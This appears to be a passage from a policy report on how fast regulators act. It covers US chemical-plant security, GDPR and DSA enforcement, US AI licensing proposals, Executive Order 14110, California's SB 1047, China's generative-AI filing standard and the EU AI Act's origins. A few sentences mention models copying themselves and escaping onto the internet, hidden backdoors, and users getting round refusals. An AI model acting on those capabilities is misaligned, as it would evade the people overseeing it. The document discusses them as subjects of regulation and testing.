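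Some of the improvement came about because the task became smaller and easier. About 600 sites left the programme between January 2013 and April 2015, accounting for roughly a quarter of the fall in unapproved plans. The office also approved plans conditionally, because it had not settled how sites should check their staff against the terrorist watchlist, and it let inspectors visit before a plan was perfect.

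Meanwhile, the backlog had delayed the inspections that would show whether sites were following their plans. According to Insurance Journal (2014), a congressional report found that by 30 June 2014 the department had not done compliance inspections at 99% of the 4,011 sites it initially considered higher-risk. When inspections began, 34 of the first 69 sites with completed reports had missed deadlines in their own plans. Inspectors recommended enforcement action against one of them, but officials chose to work with the company instead. By May 2015 the office had not issued any orders based on its compliance inspections, although a site that defied an order could be fined up to $25,000 a day.

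GAO also checked the sites' own reports. About 6,400 sites held chemicals that could form a toxic cloud, and each had to calculate how far the cloud could spread and still cause serious harm. GAO estimated that 44% had reported the wrong distance. The department used the reported distances to decide which sites were high-risk, and it did not check those from sites that fell below the threshold. According to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2019), the department now calculates the distance itself. A law that relies on an AI developer's own estimate of its training compute is open to the same sort of error unless someone checks the estimates that fall below the threshold.

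The department had conducted 3,553 compliance inspections by May 2018, but GAO (2018) found that it did not evaluate how much they had reduced the sites' vulnerability. A Senate statement in the Congressional Record (2018) called it "far from clear" that the programme reduced the risk of an attack. In HSToday's *CFATS Expiration*, the agency in charge claims that security at high-risk sites improved by an average of nearly 60%. That figure probably describes the security measures at each site, and it doesn't measure how many attacks the programme prevented.

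The programme ended on 28 July 2023, when its legal authority ran out, about five years after the department had cleared the backlog. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023), the House had voted 409 to 1 for a two-year extension, but a senator blocked the motion to consider it two days before the deadline. Senator Rand Paul argued that the rules burdened businesses, kept out new competitors and duplicated other programmes. The last point had some support from GAO, which in 2021 found some overlapping requirements in six of the eight federal chemical security programmes it compared.

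About 3,300 high-risk sites, according to Bulk Transporter, no longer had to report their chemicals or follow their approved plans. The agency could also no longer check workers against the watchlist, which it had been doing for about 300 new names a day. The programme had still not returned in November 2026, according to CBRNE Central's *Chemical Plant Security Program Remains Lapsed Three Years After Single Senate Objection*. Sites may well have kept their fences and cameras, but nobody inspects them under the programme.

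### Data protection through Paris and Dublin

The EU adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016 and gave companies until 25 May 2018 to comply. Among other duties, a company must have a legal basis, such as consent, for using someone's personal data. National authorities can fine the worst offenders up to 4% of their worldwide turnover.

These authorities issued a few small fines in 2018. The first large one came on 21 January 2019, when the French authority, CNIL, fined Google €50 million for failing to explain clearly how it used data and failing to obtain valid consent for personalised advertising. The enforcement lag was therefore 241 days, or about eight months, and less if the small fines count.

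The French case was an exception. When a company operates in several EU countries, the authority in the country of its main European establishment normally takes the lead. CNIL could act against Google only because the company's Irish office did not yet make the decisions about the data in question. Several of the largest American technology companies, including Meta and Apple, have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the cases against them went to the Irish Data Protection Commission. The commission did not fine a large technology company until December 2020, about 31 months after the GDPR began to apply, when it fined Twitter €450,000 for its handling of a data breach.

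On the day the GDPR began to apply, the Austrian privacy group noyb accused Google, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp of forcing users to accept their terms. The complaint against Google contributed to the French fine eight months later. The complaint against Facebook went to Ireland, where the final decision came on 31 December 2022, after 55 months. The cases differed in that Facebook claimed its contract with users allowed it to use their data without relying on consent, but this argument alone is unlikely to explain a difference of almost four years.

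The procedure for cross-border cases accounted for part of the extra time. The lead authority must send a draft decision to the other national authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If they can't agree, the European Data Protection Board, made up of all the authorities, makes a binding decision. The Irish commission circulated its draft on Facebook in October 2021, about 40 months after the complaint, and the later stages took roughly another 15 months. Consultation between countries therefore explains about a quarter of the delay.

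The outcome changed during those 15 months. In its draft, the Irish regulator had accepted Facebook's argument about its contract and proposed a fine of no more than €36 million. The Board rejected the argument, and the final fine was €210 million. A faster procedure that left the draft unchanged would have produced a much weaker decision. In late 2025 the EU adopted a further regulation that sets deadlines for cross-border investigations, generally 15 months, but the deadlines will not apply until 2027.

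### The Commission as sole enforcer

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) avoids the lead-authority problem for the biggest online platforms because the European Commission itself supervises their most demanding duties, as it does those of general-purpose AI providers. The Commission designated Twitter, now X, as a very large online platform in April 2023, and the heavier duties applied four months later, in late August. On 5 December 2025 it fined X €120 million. Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, identifies this as the first non-compliance decision under the Act.

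The enforcement lag was therefore about 27 months, or 31 if counted from designation. This is more than three times the lag to the first large GDPR fine and close to the lag to the first Irish fine on a technology company. The first case was slow even though central enforcement removed the need to negotiate a decision with national authorities.

The Commission found that X's paid "blue checkmark" misled users, that its advertisement archive was hard to use, and that the company obstructed researchers seeking data. According to Goodwin's *EC Issues First Non-Compliance Fine Under the DSA* (2025), the inquiry took two years, so it must have begun within about four months of the duties taking effect. In July 2024 the Commission told X of its preliminary view that the company was in breach, and it imposed the fine 17 months later.

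Even after the fine, X had 60 working days to say what it would do about the checkmark and 90 to deal with the other two breaches, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. Brandstätter and Newman (2025), in *X fined €120m for breach of EU’s Digital Services Act*, report that on the day of the fine the Commission also announced legally binding commitments from TikTok on advertising transparency. Measuring the time to the first sanction leaves out settlements like this, which may change a platform's behaviour sooner than a fine.

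One case is weak evidence for a forecast. If the Commission took 27 months to first fine a general-purpose AI provider, the fine would come in about November 2027 counting from the application date, or November 2028 counting from when its powers began.

### How far staff shortages explain the delays

The EPA was short of staff, but the asbestos rule suggests that the legal burden was the greater obstacle, because the agency worked on that rule for ten years and still lost. In about 1980, the EPA had assigned enough people and money to begin only two or three control actions on existing chemicals a year. Even two a year would have meant nearly 60 by 2009, but the agency had regulated only five chemicals by then. The comparison is rough, because some actions would have failed or taken years. A heavy legal burden also makes a staff shortage worse, since each rule needs more analysts and lawyers.

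The plant-security backlog is a better test because the office's output changed so quickly. It approved about 3 plans a month in the second half of 2012 and 85 a month in 2014. Officials credited the team reviews, clearer guidance, a new case management system and smaller inspection teams. They also moved inspectors onto plan reviews, but GAO did not list a larger workforce among the improvements. The officials had an obvious reason to praise their own reforms, and the conditional approvals contributed to the increase. But no plausible amount of hiring could explain so large a rise in two years, so procedure must have been the main cause of the backlog.

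A comparison with the Coast Guard suggests that staffing partly explains the chemical programme's slow progress. The Coast Guard, part of the same department, ran a similar security programme for ships and ports. According to a House committee report quoted by Chemical Facility Security News (2012), those sites had assessed their vulnerabilities and written security plans within two years of the law. The Coast Guard already had people in the ports, whereas the chemical office had to find staff and invent a procedure at the same time. An existing agency with experienced inspectors may therefore be more useful than a new one with the same number of posts. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a written plan still has to be approved.

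In Europe the causes are harder to separate. The Facebook complaint spent 40 months in Ireland before there was a draft decision. That could reflect too few investigators, cumbersome Irish procedure, caution about facing a rich company in court, or all of these. A staff shortage is a less likely explanation for the long wait after the preliminary findings against X, because a shortage would more likely have delayed the start of the investigation, which began early. X had a right to see the evidence and respond, and the Commission needed a decision that could survive an appeal. Both take time however many officials are available.

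Political pressure is another possible reason for the wait. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio denounced the fine as an attack on American technology companies, according to Al Bawaba's *EU fines X €120M in first major DSA action* (2025). The Associated Press had warned in *EU fines Elon Musk's X 120 million euros* (2025), published by PBS, that the decision could rekindle tensions with Washington over free speech. These reactions show that the Commission risked conflict with Washington by imposing the fine, but they are not evidence that it delayed the decision for that reason.

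The American evidence on politics is stronger. After a change of administration, the EPA scrapped its 2020 assessment of methylene chloride and replaced it with one that later failed in court. The Senate's failure to renew the plant-security programme undid the work of an office that had finally caught up. Politicians also control staff funding, so the political and staffing explanations overlap. Congress has extended the EPA's power to charge chemical companies fees under TSCA only until 11 December 2026, according to National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026).

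## Licensing proposals and the first American reporting duty, 2023 to January 2025

American politicians took up the idea of licensing AI developers in the spring of 2023, about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, but Congress never made it law. The first federal duty on frontier developers came from an executive order, which required them to send reports to the government but did not require them to ask for permission.

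### The case for a licence

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a Senate Judiciary subcommittee to regulate companies like his. He proposed "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" (quoted in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers*, 2024) and that could revoke licences. According to an excerpt carried by Hygo News, he also wanted models to pass specific tests before release, such as a test of whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the internet, and wanted independent experts to check the results.

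Senator Lindsey Graham compared the proposal to nuclear licensing, since nobody can build a reactor without permission. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, he argued that a company would behave better if an agency could put it out of business, and Altman agreed. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, preferred the FDA as a model. He wanted a safety review before a company offered a product to a hundred million people, and an agency that could recall the product afterwards. The law firm Pillsbury lists Graham and three Democratic senators among the supporters of a federal AI agency.

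IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, disagreed. She wanted existing regulators to enforce rules for particular uses of AI, such as elections. She conceded, though, that some tools might need a licence. Senator Christopher Coons replied that those regulators lacked money and legal powers.

Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation* proposed a fuller design with three parts. Experts, companies and the public would first develop safety standards. Compulsory disclosure, audits and whistleblower protection would let regulators see what developers were doing. The third part was compliance, with increasingly strict options: voluntary certification, then an authority that could inspect and fine, then licences. According to the paper, voluntary schemes would probably be insufficient, but licensing the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk.

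Under the paper's version of a development licence, a company would have to protect its models against theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before starting a training run. The paper's best example of why this might matter is Meta's LLaMA. Researchers had to apply for access to the model in February 2023, but within a week users had posted its parameters on several websites, so a rule that applied only at wide release would have come too late. Another argument in the paper is that governments already regulate some research before there is a product. Builders of experimental aircraft in the United States need a special certificate to test them, and most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens must register and allow inspections.

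Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who had led the May hearing, published a legislative framework on 8 September 2023. An independent oversight body would license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To get a licence, a company would have to test its models before release, manage their risks and report harmful incidents. The body could audit licence holders, and people harmed by AI could sue. The framework was a short outline rather than a bill, so it did not specify how well a model had to do in testing or how long the body could take to decide on an application.

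### Protection for incumbents

Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns against regulation, published *Congress should not create Sam Altman's regulatory moat for AI* in the week of the hearing. The group argued that Altman could easily support licensing because OpenAI already had billions of dollars in backing, and that a start-up with a better product might stay below the threshold to avoid compliance costs.

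The Brookings article makes a similar argument from experience. From 2013 to 2017, its author chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which oversees more than three million licences to use the radio spectrum. Broadcasters' licences originally came with expectations about fairness and diversity of voices. By his account, the industry got these expectations weakened or removed, while the licences continued to keep competitors out.

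He adds that licensing would miss the many free models that anyone can download and modify. The FCC had the same trouble with pirate radio stations, one of which was just a laptop and an ordinary transmitter in a Brooklyn attic.

The comparison with radio is weak in one respect, because an AI agency could license every company that met its standard. A spectrum licence has to exclude somebody, since two stations can't use the same frequency in the same place. The two objections also conflict, because a licence gives its holder little protection if customers can switch to a free unlicensed model. The remaining concern is the cost of compliance, which depends on where the threshold lies and how expensive the tests are.

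*Frontier AI Regulation* concedes that regulation can strengthen incumbents. It suggests subsidies for smaller developers, and waiting periods before officials can take jobs at companies they have regulated. These measures would help with entry costs and conflicts of interest, but would do less about the gradual loss of public duties that the former FCC chairman describes. That loss is his strongest evidence because it happened in a real licensing system over a long period. He would keep the new agency and the standards, apply the standards to everyone who offers AI, and drop the licence.

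### Licensing without a reliable test

A licensing agency has to decide what counts as passing an evaluation. *Frontier AI Regulation* acknowledged in 2023 that nobody had a comprehensive set of evaluations for dangerous capabilities. Testers mostly chose an unwanted behaviour and tried improvised ways of getting the model to produce it. The paper called for tests that worked the same way on different models, relied less on the tester's judgment and gave strong evidence that a model had the capability being tested. It also warned that a shallow outside test could give false assurance.

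Marcus also told the senators that a high test score reveals little about how a model will handle something new if the test material was in its training data. Outsiders could not allow for this because companies did not disclose what that data contained.

The paper proposed developing the tests and giving regulators more information before licensing anyone. An agency could also start with crude tests, but the Atomic Energy Commission's loose standard for construction permits had left it free to approve the reactor near Detroit despite its own experts' doubts. An AI agency with the same freedom would also be vulnerable to legal challenges.

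### Speech, due process and agency authority

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine how companies might challenge an American licensing law. They favour restricting dangerous models and conclude that a carefully written law could survive, so the obstacles they concede deserve particular attention.

The first challenge would rest on the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Mark and Scher argue that the amendment probably protects training algorithms, because engineers write them and discuss them with each other. It probably doesn't protect a model's weights, or parameters, because these are instructions to a machine that no human can read as an argument. They rely partly on a 1990s case about an academic's encryption program, in which the courts were more favourable to code that people read than to code that only computers read. That case is not binding, and the Supreme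 Court has never decided whether software is speech.

The text a model produces is harder to exclude from protection as speech. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect it as the speech of the person using the model, and they advise legislators to plan for this. A rule requiring a company to get permission before releasing a model would then be a "prior restraint", a restriction imposed before anyone has spoken. Courts can accept such a licensing system if it has clear standards, prompt decisions and access to judicial review, and if the government bears the burden of justifying a refusal.

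These conditions fit badly with the drug model that Marcus recommended, which makes the company bear the burden of proof and the losses from delay. If courts applied them strictly, the agency would have to answer quickly and prove that an AI model was dangerous. That would be closer to the 1938 drug law than to the 1962 amendments.

The law would also have to meet a stricter standard if it restricted speech because of its content. Checking whether a model explains how to make a biological weapon means judging what its text says. Mark and Scher think such a check could still meet that standard. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government stop a group from teaching conflict resolution to designated terrorist organisations, without proof of an imminent attack. That precedent supports checks for weapons instructions but is much less useful for vaguer risks.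 It would not help an official who refused a licence because of a chatbot's politics. Americans for Prosperity feared this might happen to a conservative search engine's chatbot.

A second challenge would concern due process, the constitutional rule that the government must follow a fair procedure before it takes away someone's property or liberty. This matters most for Graham's proposal to let an agency revoke licences. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court held that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without first holding a hearing on whether he might be liable. An AI company would probably have a similar right to a hearing once it held a licence. Mark and Scher suggest licences that expire unless renewed, so that companies cannot claim an indefinite right to them.

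In an emergency, the agency could act before giving the developer a hearing. The Court has allowed officials to seize diseased food before hearing from its owner, and Mark and Scher expect it to treat a dangerous model the same way if the government has evidence of an imminent threat. Due process therefore seems a manageable obstacle. Mark and Scher leave open whether the government would have to compensate a company that had spent heavily on a model it could no longer release.

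The most serious problem is that no existing agency has explicit power to license general-purpose models. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which knows the most about testing such models, can write standards but cannot enforce them. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court has required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic or political importance. In 2024 it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of the statutes they administer. Only Congress could therefore create a legally secure licensing system.

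Even with a new statute, the agency would have to write rules through the ordinary procedure. For an important rule, White House review can take 90 days, public comment commonly takes 30 to 60, and a final review can take another 90:

90 + 60 + 90 = 240 days

This leaves out the time to draft the rule and answer the comments. The agency would also need clearance to put standard questions to ten or more companies. Mark and Scher say clearance can take up to 208 days, although the steps they list add up to 268. The agency could do some of this work in parallel, but might have to repeat it whenever it changed its tests.

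The proposal calls for Congress to exempt AI licensing from much of this procedure. That would make licensing faster, but public comment lets small companies and outside researchers object to a rule that suits the largest developers. A quick rule would still need good evidence, because courts can strike down a standard as "arbitrary and capricious". The lack of reliable tests would therefore weaken the agency's legal position as well as its decisions.

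### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, the most powerful models. The companies had to describe their current and planned training, who held the model's weights, and how the weights were protected from theft. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model behave dangerously. The order did not require a model to reach a set score before release.

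The duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was a thousand times lower, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. Companies also had to report the location and total power of any computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second. For Nvidia H100 chips at their peak speed, that means:

10^20 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 101,000 chips

At 50% utilisation, a cluster of this size would reach 10^26 operations in about 23 days. The government could therefore use the cluster reports to identify companies able to cross the model threshold within a month, whether or not they had announced a model.

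The order drew its legal authority from the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president direct industry to meet the needs of national defence. Critics said that Congress had written the Act to secure supplies, not to regulate the safety of future products. Mark and Scher largely agree, and they doubt that it could support a power to block a model's release. But the Act contains a section on compulsory information-gathering, which gives a reporting duty much firmer support than a licence would have had. No court ruled on the question because nobody challenged the order while it was in force.

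At the end of January 2024 the White House announced that it had used the Act to compel developers to report to Commerce, including on their safety tests. Later that year the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, conducted a pilot survey. On 11 September 2024 the bureau published a proposed rule that would make the reports quarterly. Companies would tell the bureau about any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including those planned for the next six months, and would then have 30 days to answer its questions. The bureau estimated that at most 15 companies were above the thresholds.

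The Commerce Department had not issued a final rule or announced any penalties when President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Biden had signed the order 448 days earlier, and the reporting duty had been due to start just under a year before the revocation.

The government didn't publish the reports, so outsiders can't tell how complete they were or whether officials acted on them. The reports probably dealt more with computing clusters and plans than with finished models, because hardly any publicly available models had passed 10^26 operations by then.

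The order shows that a government can impose a reporting duty quickly if it already has the power to demand information. Commerce began imposing the duty in about three months, although the formal rule was still unfinished after nearly fifteen. But the next president can remove a duty created by order just as easily, while a duty set by statute would have stayed in force unless Congress repealed it.

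### California's SB 1047

California came close to enacting a stricter regime. Senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024, and the legislature passed it at the end of August. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train, as well as some expensive modifications of them.

Before training a model, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. It would also have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor every year. The developer would have judged the risk itself, and no official would have had to approve the release, so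 this was not licensing. If the developer judged badly, the state's attorney general could have sued. For the most serious breaches, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for a repeat offence.

Opponents focused on developers' liability for what other people did with their models. Companies and researchers who published model weights worried about this because they could not control later modifications or recall copies. The shutdown duty raised the same concern, although amendments limited it to copies the developer still controlled. Anthropic objected to a proposed state agency for frontier models and to penalties before any harm occurred. In August the legislature dropped the agency, narrowed the attorney general's power to seek penalties before harm, and removed criminal penalties for false statements to the state. Anthropic then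 said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI still opposed it and argued that such rules should come from the federal government.

OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 is some evidence against the charge that it wanted regulation to protect it from new rivals. A company seeking that protection might have welcomed the bill, which would have put heavy fixed costs on anyone who trained a very large model. But the bill would also have exposed OpenAI to lawsuits, and it offered no licence to keep competitors out, so the company's opposition doesn't prove that Altman's licensing proposal was disinterested.

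Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected in his veto message that it covered models based on their size and cost, whether or not they were used in risky settings, and that smaller models might be just as dangerous. This resembled Montgomery's case for regulating uses. Yet a year later he signed the bill's successor, SB 53, which has the same 10^26 threshold but does not forbid developers to release models they consider dangerous. The size test alone therefore probably did not decide the veto.

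## China's filing requirement for generative AI, 2023 to 2026

China already required companies to get official clearance before offering a chatbot to the public while California was debating a bill that left release decisions to developers. The rule is in the Cyberspace Administration of China's (CAC's) *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), or Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. The CAC, the country's internet regulator, runs the process. Officials call this process filing, but a company may not launch until it has completed it, so it works as pre-release approval.

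### The earlier algorithm register

*Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) traces the procedure the CAC used in 2023 to rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022. Those rules required companies to register algorithms that select or rank what people see online if the service could influence public opinion. The CAC set up an online portal and began publishing approved entries that August. In January 2023, further rules extended the duty to AI-generated images, video and voices. By June, the CAC had published a list of 41 companies working with such tools, according to TechNode's *China's Cyberspace Administration launches register for AI services* (2023).

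The older register still exists, and by November 2025 it held 5,822 algorithms from 3,787 organisations. A company with its own public chatbot must therefore file twice, once for the algorithm and once for the model behind it. It can complete the algorithm filing entirely online, but the model filing takes much more work.

### How a company files a model

The filing requirement applies to services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. The rules don't define which services these are, but Pi and colleagues find that in practice the requirement covers every AI service open to the Chinese public, including those built on foreign models. Coverage therefore depends on a service's audience, whereas in the EU and California it depends on training compute. A small company with a public companion app has to file, but a company that trains a far larger model for its own use does not.

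The company first assesses its own model. Since November 2025 the benchmark has been a national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which developed from a technical document of February 2024. It lists 31 types of risk and sets these tests:

| Test | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers on all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by hand, 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers free of the risks |
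| Questions the model must refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model must answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |
| Training data | None | 4,000 items of each type by hand, 10% of the data by software | At least 96% acceptable by hand, 98% by software |

The third test prevents a company from passing with a model that refuses political questions. The model must give acceptable answers on subjects including China's political system, history and ethnic groups. Companies must also keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords for screening content and update it every week.

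A company writes its own test questions. The standard requires at least 50 for each of 17 risks and 20 for each of the other 14:

17 × 50 + 14 × 20 = 1,130

The company can distribute the remaining 870 questions as it likes. A risk such as disclosing trade secrets needs only 20 questions, or 1% of the smallest permitted bank. Because the 90% pass mark applies to the whole sample, a model could fail every question about trade secrets and still pass.

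The official review therefore matters a great deal. Companies apply through their local cyberspace office, according to China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). They submit the self-assessment, the service agreement, the rules for labelling training data, the keyword list and the test questions. According to Pi and colleagues, the local office then consults the company repeatedly and tests the model, although no rule explicitly provides for this stage. Pi and colleagues are unsure whether officials can verify such detailed submissions. The review work is also concentrated in a few places. Beijing accounts for over 200 models, about 30% of the national total, according to the city government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026).

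If the CAC approves the service at national level, it issues a filing number and adds the service to a public list. It publishes only basic details, such as the provider and purpose. The company must report any change to its filed information within ten working days. After an important model update, the standard calls for a new in-house assessment but not a new official one.

The lists show approvals but not applications, so they don't show how long companies usually wait or how many are refused. Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot, was fully open to the public by September 2023, according to *Missing Value Chain in Generative AI Governance China as an example* (2024), within weeks of the Measures taking effect. Apple seems to have waited much longer. ITHome's *苹果 iPhone 15 Pro 及后续机型国行版备案大模型编号* (2026) reports that Apple Intelligence, the company's set of AI features, completed its filing on 8 July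 2026 under a number containing the digits 20250616. If those digits are the date of Apple's application, approval took almost 13 months. But they may record some other step, and an American company's wait may not be typical.

### The lighter route and the official counts

A company that builds a product on an already approved model, for instance by sending its users' questions to DeepSeek, can register the product with the local office, which records it without a full review. This lets the CAC concentrate on the underlying models.

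*Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (Cui, 2025) gives the earliest total, 64 approved services by December 2023. The latest total is 1,245 at the end of October 2026, from ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026). The totals in between come from Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* and from two MLex reports, *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator* (2025) and *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

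| Date | Services approved nationally | Products registered locally | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | – | Cui |
| August 2024 | 188 | – | Cui |
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 | Digital Policy Alert |
| June 2025 | 439 | 233 | MLex |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 | MLex |
| August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 | ABC Color |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 | ABC Color |

The CAC approved an average of about 20 services a month in 2024, 37 a month in 2025 and 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026. These figures don't show how many frontier developers there are, since one company can file several services and many services are small.

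### Removals and campaigns

A company that launches without filing can be fined and have its service taken down, and in extreme cases the people responsible can face criminal charges. Online platforms do much of the routine checking. Some app stores have removed apps that broke the rules and now ask for a filing number before listing a new app.

The CAC also runs periodic campaigns, including one in 2025 that targeted unfiled models early on. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展* reports that Shanghai officials directed 15 platforms, including the social network Xiaohongshu and the video site Bilibili, to remove unfiled AI products and unauthorised face- and voice-cloning tools. By June, platforms in the city had removed more than 820,000 items, acted against 1,400 accounts and taken 2,700 AI agents offline. Officials also summoned the company behind Zhumengdao, a chat app whose characters had produced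 vulgar content. Most local penalties that year were for content or missing filings.

Another campaign, planned to last four months, began at the end of April 2026. HK01's *網信辦開展為期4個月專項行動 重點整治AI應用亂象 嚴打假信息* lists failure to file first among its targets. The CAC reported action against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products in the first phase, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), over six times the number of services and products on both official lists in October. The CAC did not report how many of the 14,000 lacked a filing and how many had broken other rules, such as the duty to label AI-generated content. Even so, a great deal of AI was probably reaching the public without approval.

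The campaign may have pushed some companies to file. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* lists 48 new approvals for January and February 2026, and its next notice lists 72 for March and April, an average of 30 a month. The average rose to 61 from May to August, but it had already been about 52 in the second half of 2025, so approvals may have been unusually low in early 2026. Local registrations are better evidence of an effect. They averaged 24 a month from January to April, 50 from May to August, and 112 in September and October.

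### Weapons and loss of control

The standard's 31 risks are mostly kinds of content. Eight come under "socialist core values" and include pornography, harmful false information and inciting people to overthrow the state. Nine are forms of discrimination. The rest concern business conduct, personal rights such as privacy, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. None explicitly covers biological weapons, cyberattacks or a model escaping human control. A company could include questions about weapons under terrorism or national security, but the standard does not require it to.

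In a note on the Standardization Administration's earlier draft, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, described the main aim as preventing content "the Communist Party finds objectionable". The final version has much more on training data, and also requires companies to check models for hidden backdoors and monitor for malicious inputs. These requirements are useful for security, but they don't measure what a model could help someone do. A model that refuses 95% of forbidden questions may still have dangerous knowledge that a user can reach by getting round the refusals.

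Other Chinese rules come a little closer to addressing severe risks. Under a September 2025 guide, providers are to report serious incidents immediately in some cases, such as when more than 10,000 users are affected, but according to Mondaq the guide's examples are again breaches of core values and large data leaks. A draft on ethics review, published for comment in August 2025, would require a second review by experts for research on highly autonomous decision systems. That could cover some of the work most relevant to loss of control, including work that never becomes a public service. However, none of the tests in the standard covers what an agent does when it acts on its own. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) goes further and concludes that China's rules don't reach AI agents at all, which is too strong for consumer products because the campaigns removed agents from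 platforms.

### Why companies filed so quickly

Access to the market is the most convincing explanation. An unfiled service can't lawfully reach the Chinese public, which included more than 700 million users of generative AI by June 2026. Even Apple went through the process, and in September 2026 it updated the Chinese certification of its newer iPhones to list its own filing and two models from Alibaba, whose AI it is building into its features. Applicants lose sales when approval is delayed, as drug companies did after 1962. In the United States, federal officials influenced AI releases only informally in 2026, and companies faced no comparable legal bar.

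This explains why companies applied. The CAC was probably able to process their applications mainly because it already had a portal, local offices and a year's experience with algorithm filings. It also had a long-standing list of forbidden content, so it could set a standard for passing without reliable tests for dangerous capabilities. The lack of such tests was a problem for American licensing proposals. China's speed is therefore weak evidence that another government could license models for severe risks just as quickly.

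Companies' dependence on the state may also have helped, but there is less direct evidence for this. Shenzhen offers up to 1 million yuan for each algorithm entered on the older register, which may inflate the number of entries. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft the national standard. Their involvement could mean that they had little choice about cooperating, or that they got tests they could pass.

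### What companies can do without filing

Article 2 of the Measures exempts companies and research bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. According to *平衡与发展*, a note from the law firm Han Kun (段, 蔡 and 金, 2023), the CAC added this exemption after comments on its April 2023 draft, and the change greatly reduced the burden on companies still developing models. A developer can therefore train a model of any size, use it internally or sell it only abroad without filing under the Measures. China has no equivalent of the development licence in some American proposals.

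The filing requirement is less clear for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A Chinese company that runs one as a public chatbot has to file. But the Measures regulate services, and publishing a model's parameters probably does not count as one. The 2026 campaign targeted poor safety management of open-source models, among other things, but the CAC's first-phase results mention the removal of nine open-source datasets and no models.

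The CAC can arrange to have services from abroad blocked. This protects the Chinese market from unapproved models but does not regulate how foreign companies train them.

The CAC extended the system further in 2026. By September it had approved ten services that run on phones, for which the standard requires keyword filters on the device. Rules on chatbots that imitate people took effect in July, and ABC Color reports that the September and October approvals included one such service. A comprehensive AI law has been in the government's legislative plan since 2023, but the legislature had not passed it by October 2026. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026) reports that the state planning agency called in July for faster work on the law. Until it passes, model filing rests on interim measures that are more than three years old.

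## The EU's rules for general-purpose models up to August 2026

The EU's AI Act covers severe risks that China's filing standard leaves out, including help with biological weapons and a model escaping human control. But a company can release even its most capable model in the EU without an official's approval, provided it has told the European Commission about the model, assessed the risks and taken steps to reduce them.

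### A late addition to the Act

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021 to regulate particular uses of AI. Its strictest requirements were for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and policing, and it had no separate rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by the end of 2023 the European Parliament and the member states had added rules for the models themselves. One draft, in Algolia's *Article 52b*, puts the procedure for the largest models in a "Title VIIIA", so that the later titles did not need renumbering.

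In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy resisted the proposed rules for general-purpose models and suggested that developers follow codes of conduct instead, at first without penalties. The final Act has binding duties and fines, but it also provides for a code of practice and a first year in which the Commission could not penalise anyone. That first year was therefore quite close to what the three governments had wanted.

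The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties for general-purpose models applied a year later, and the Commission could enforce them a year after that. Models released before the duties began had until August 2027 to comply, but this extension covered few of the models that worried officials in 2026, because most of those were newer.

### How a model comes under the heavier duties

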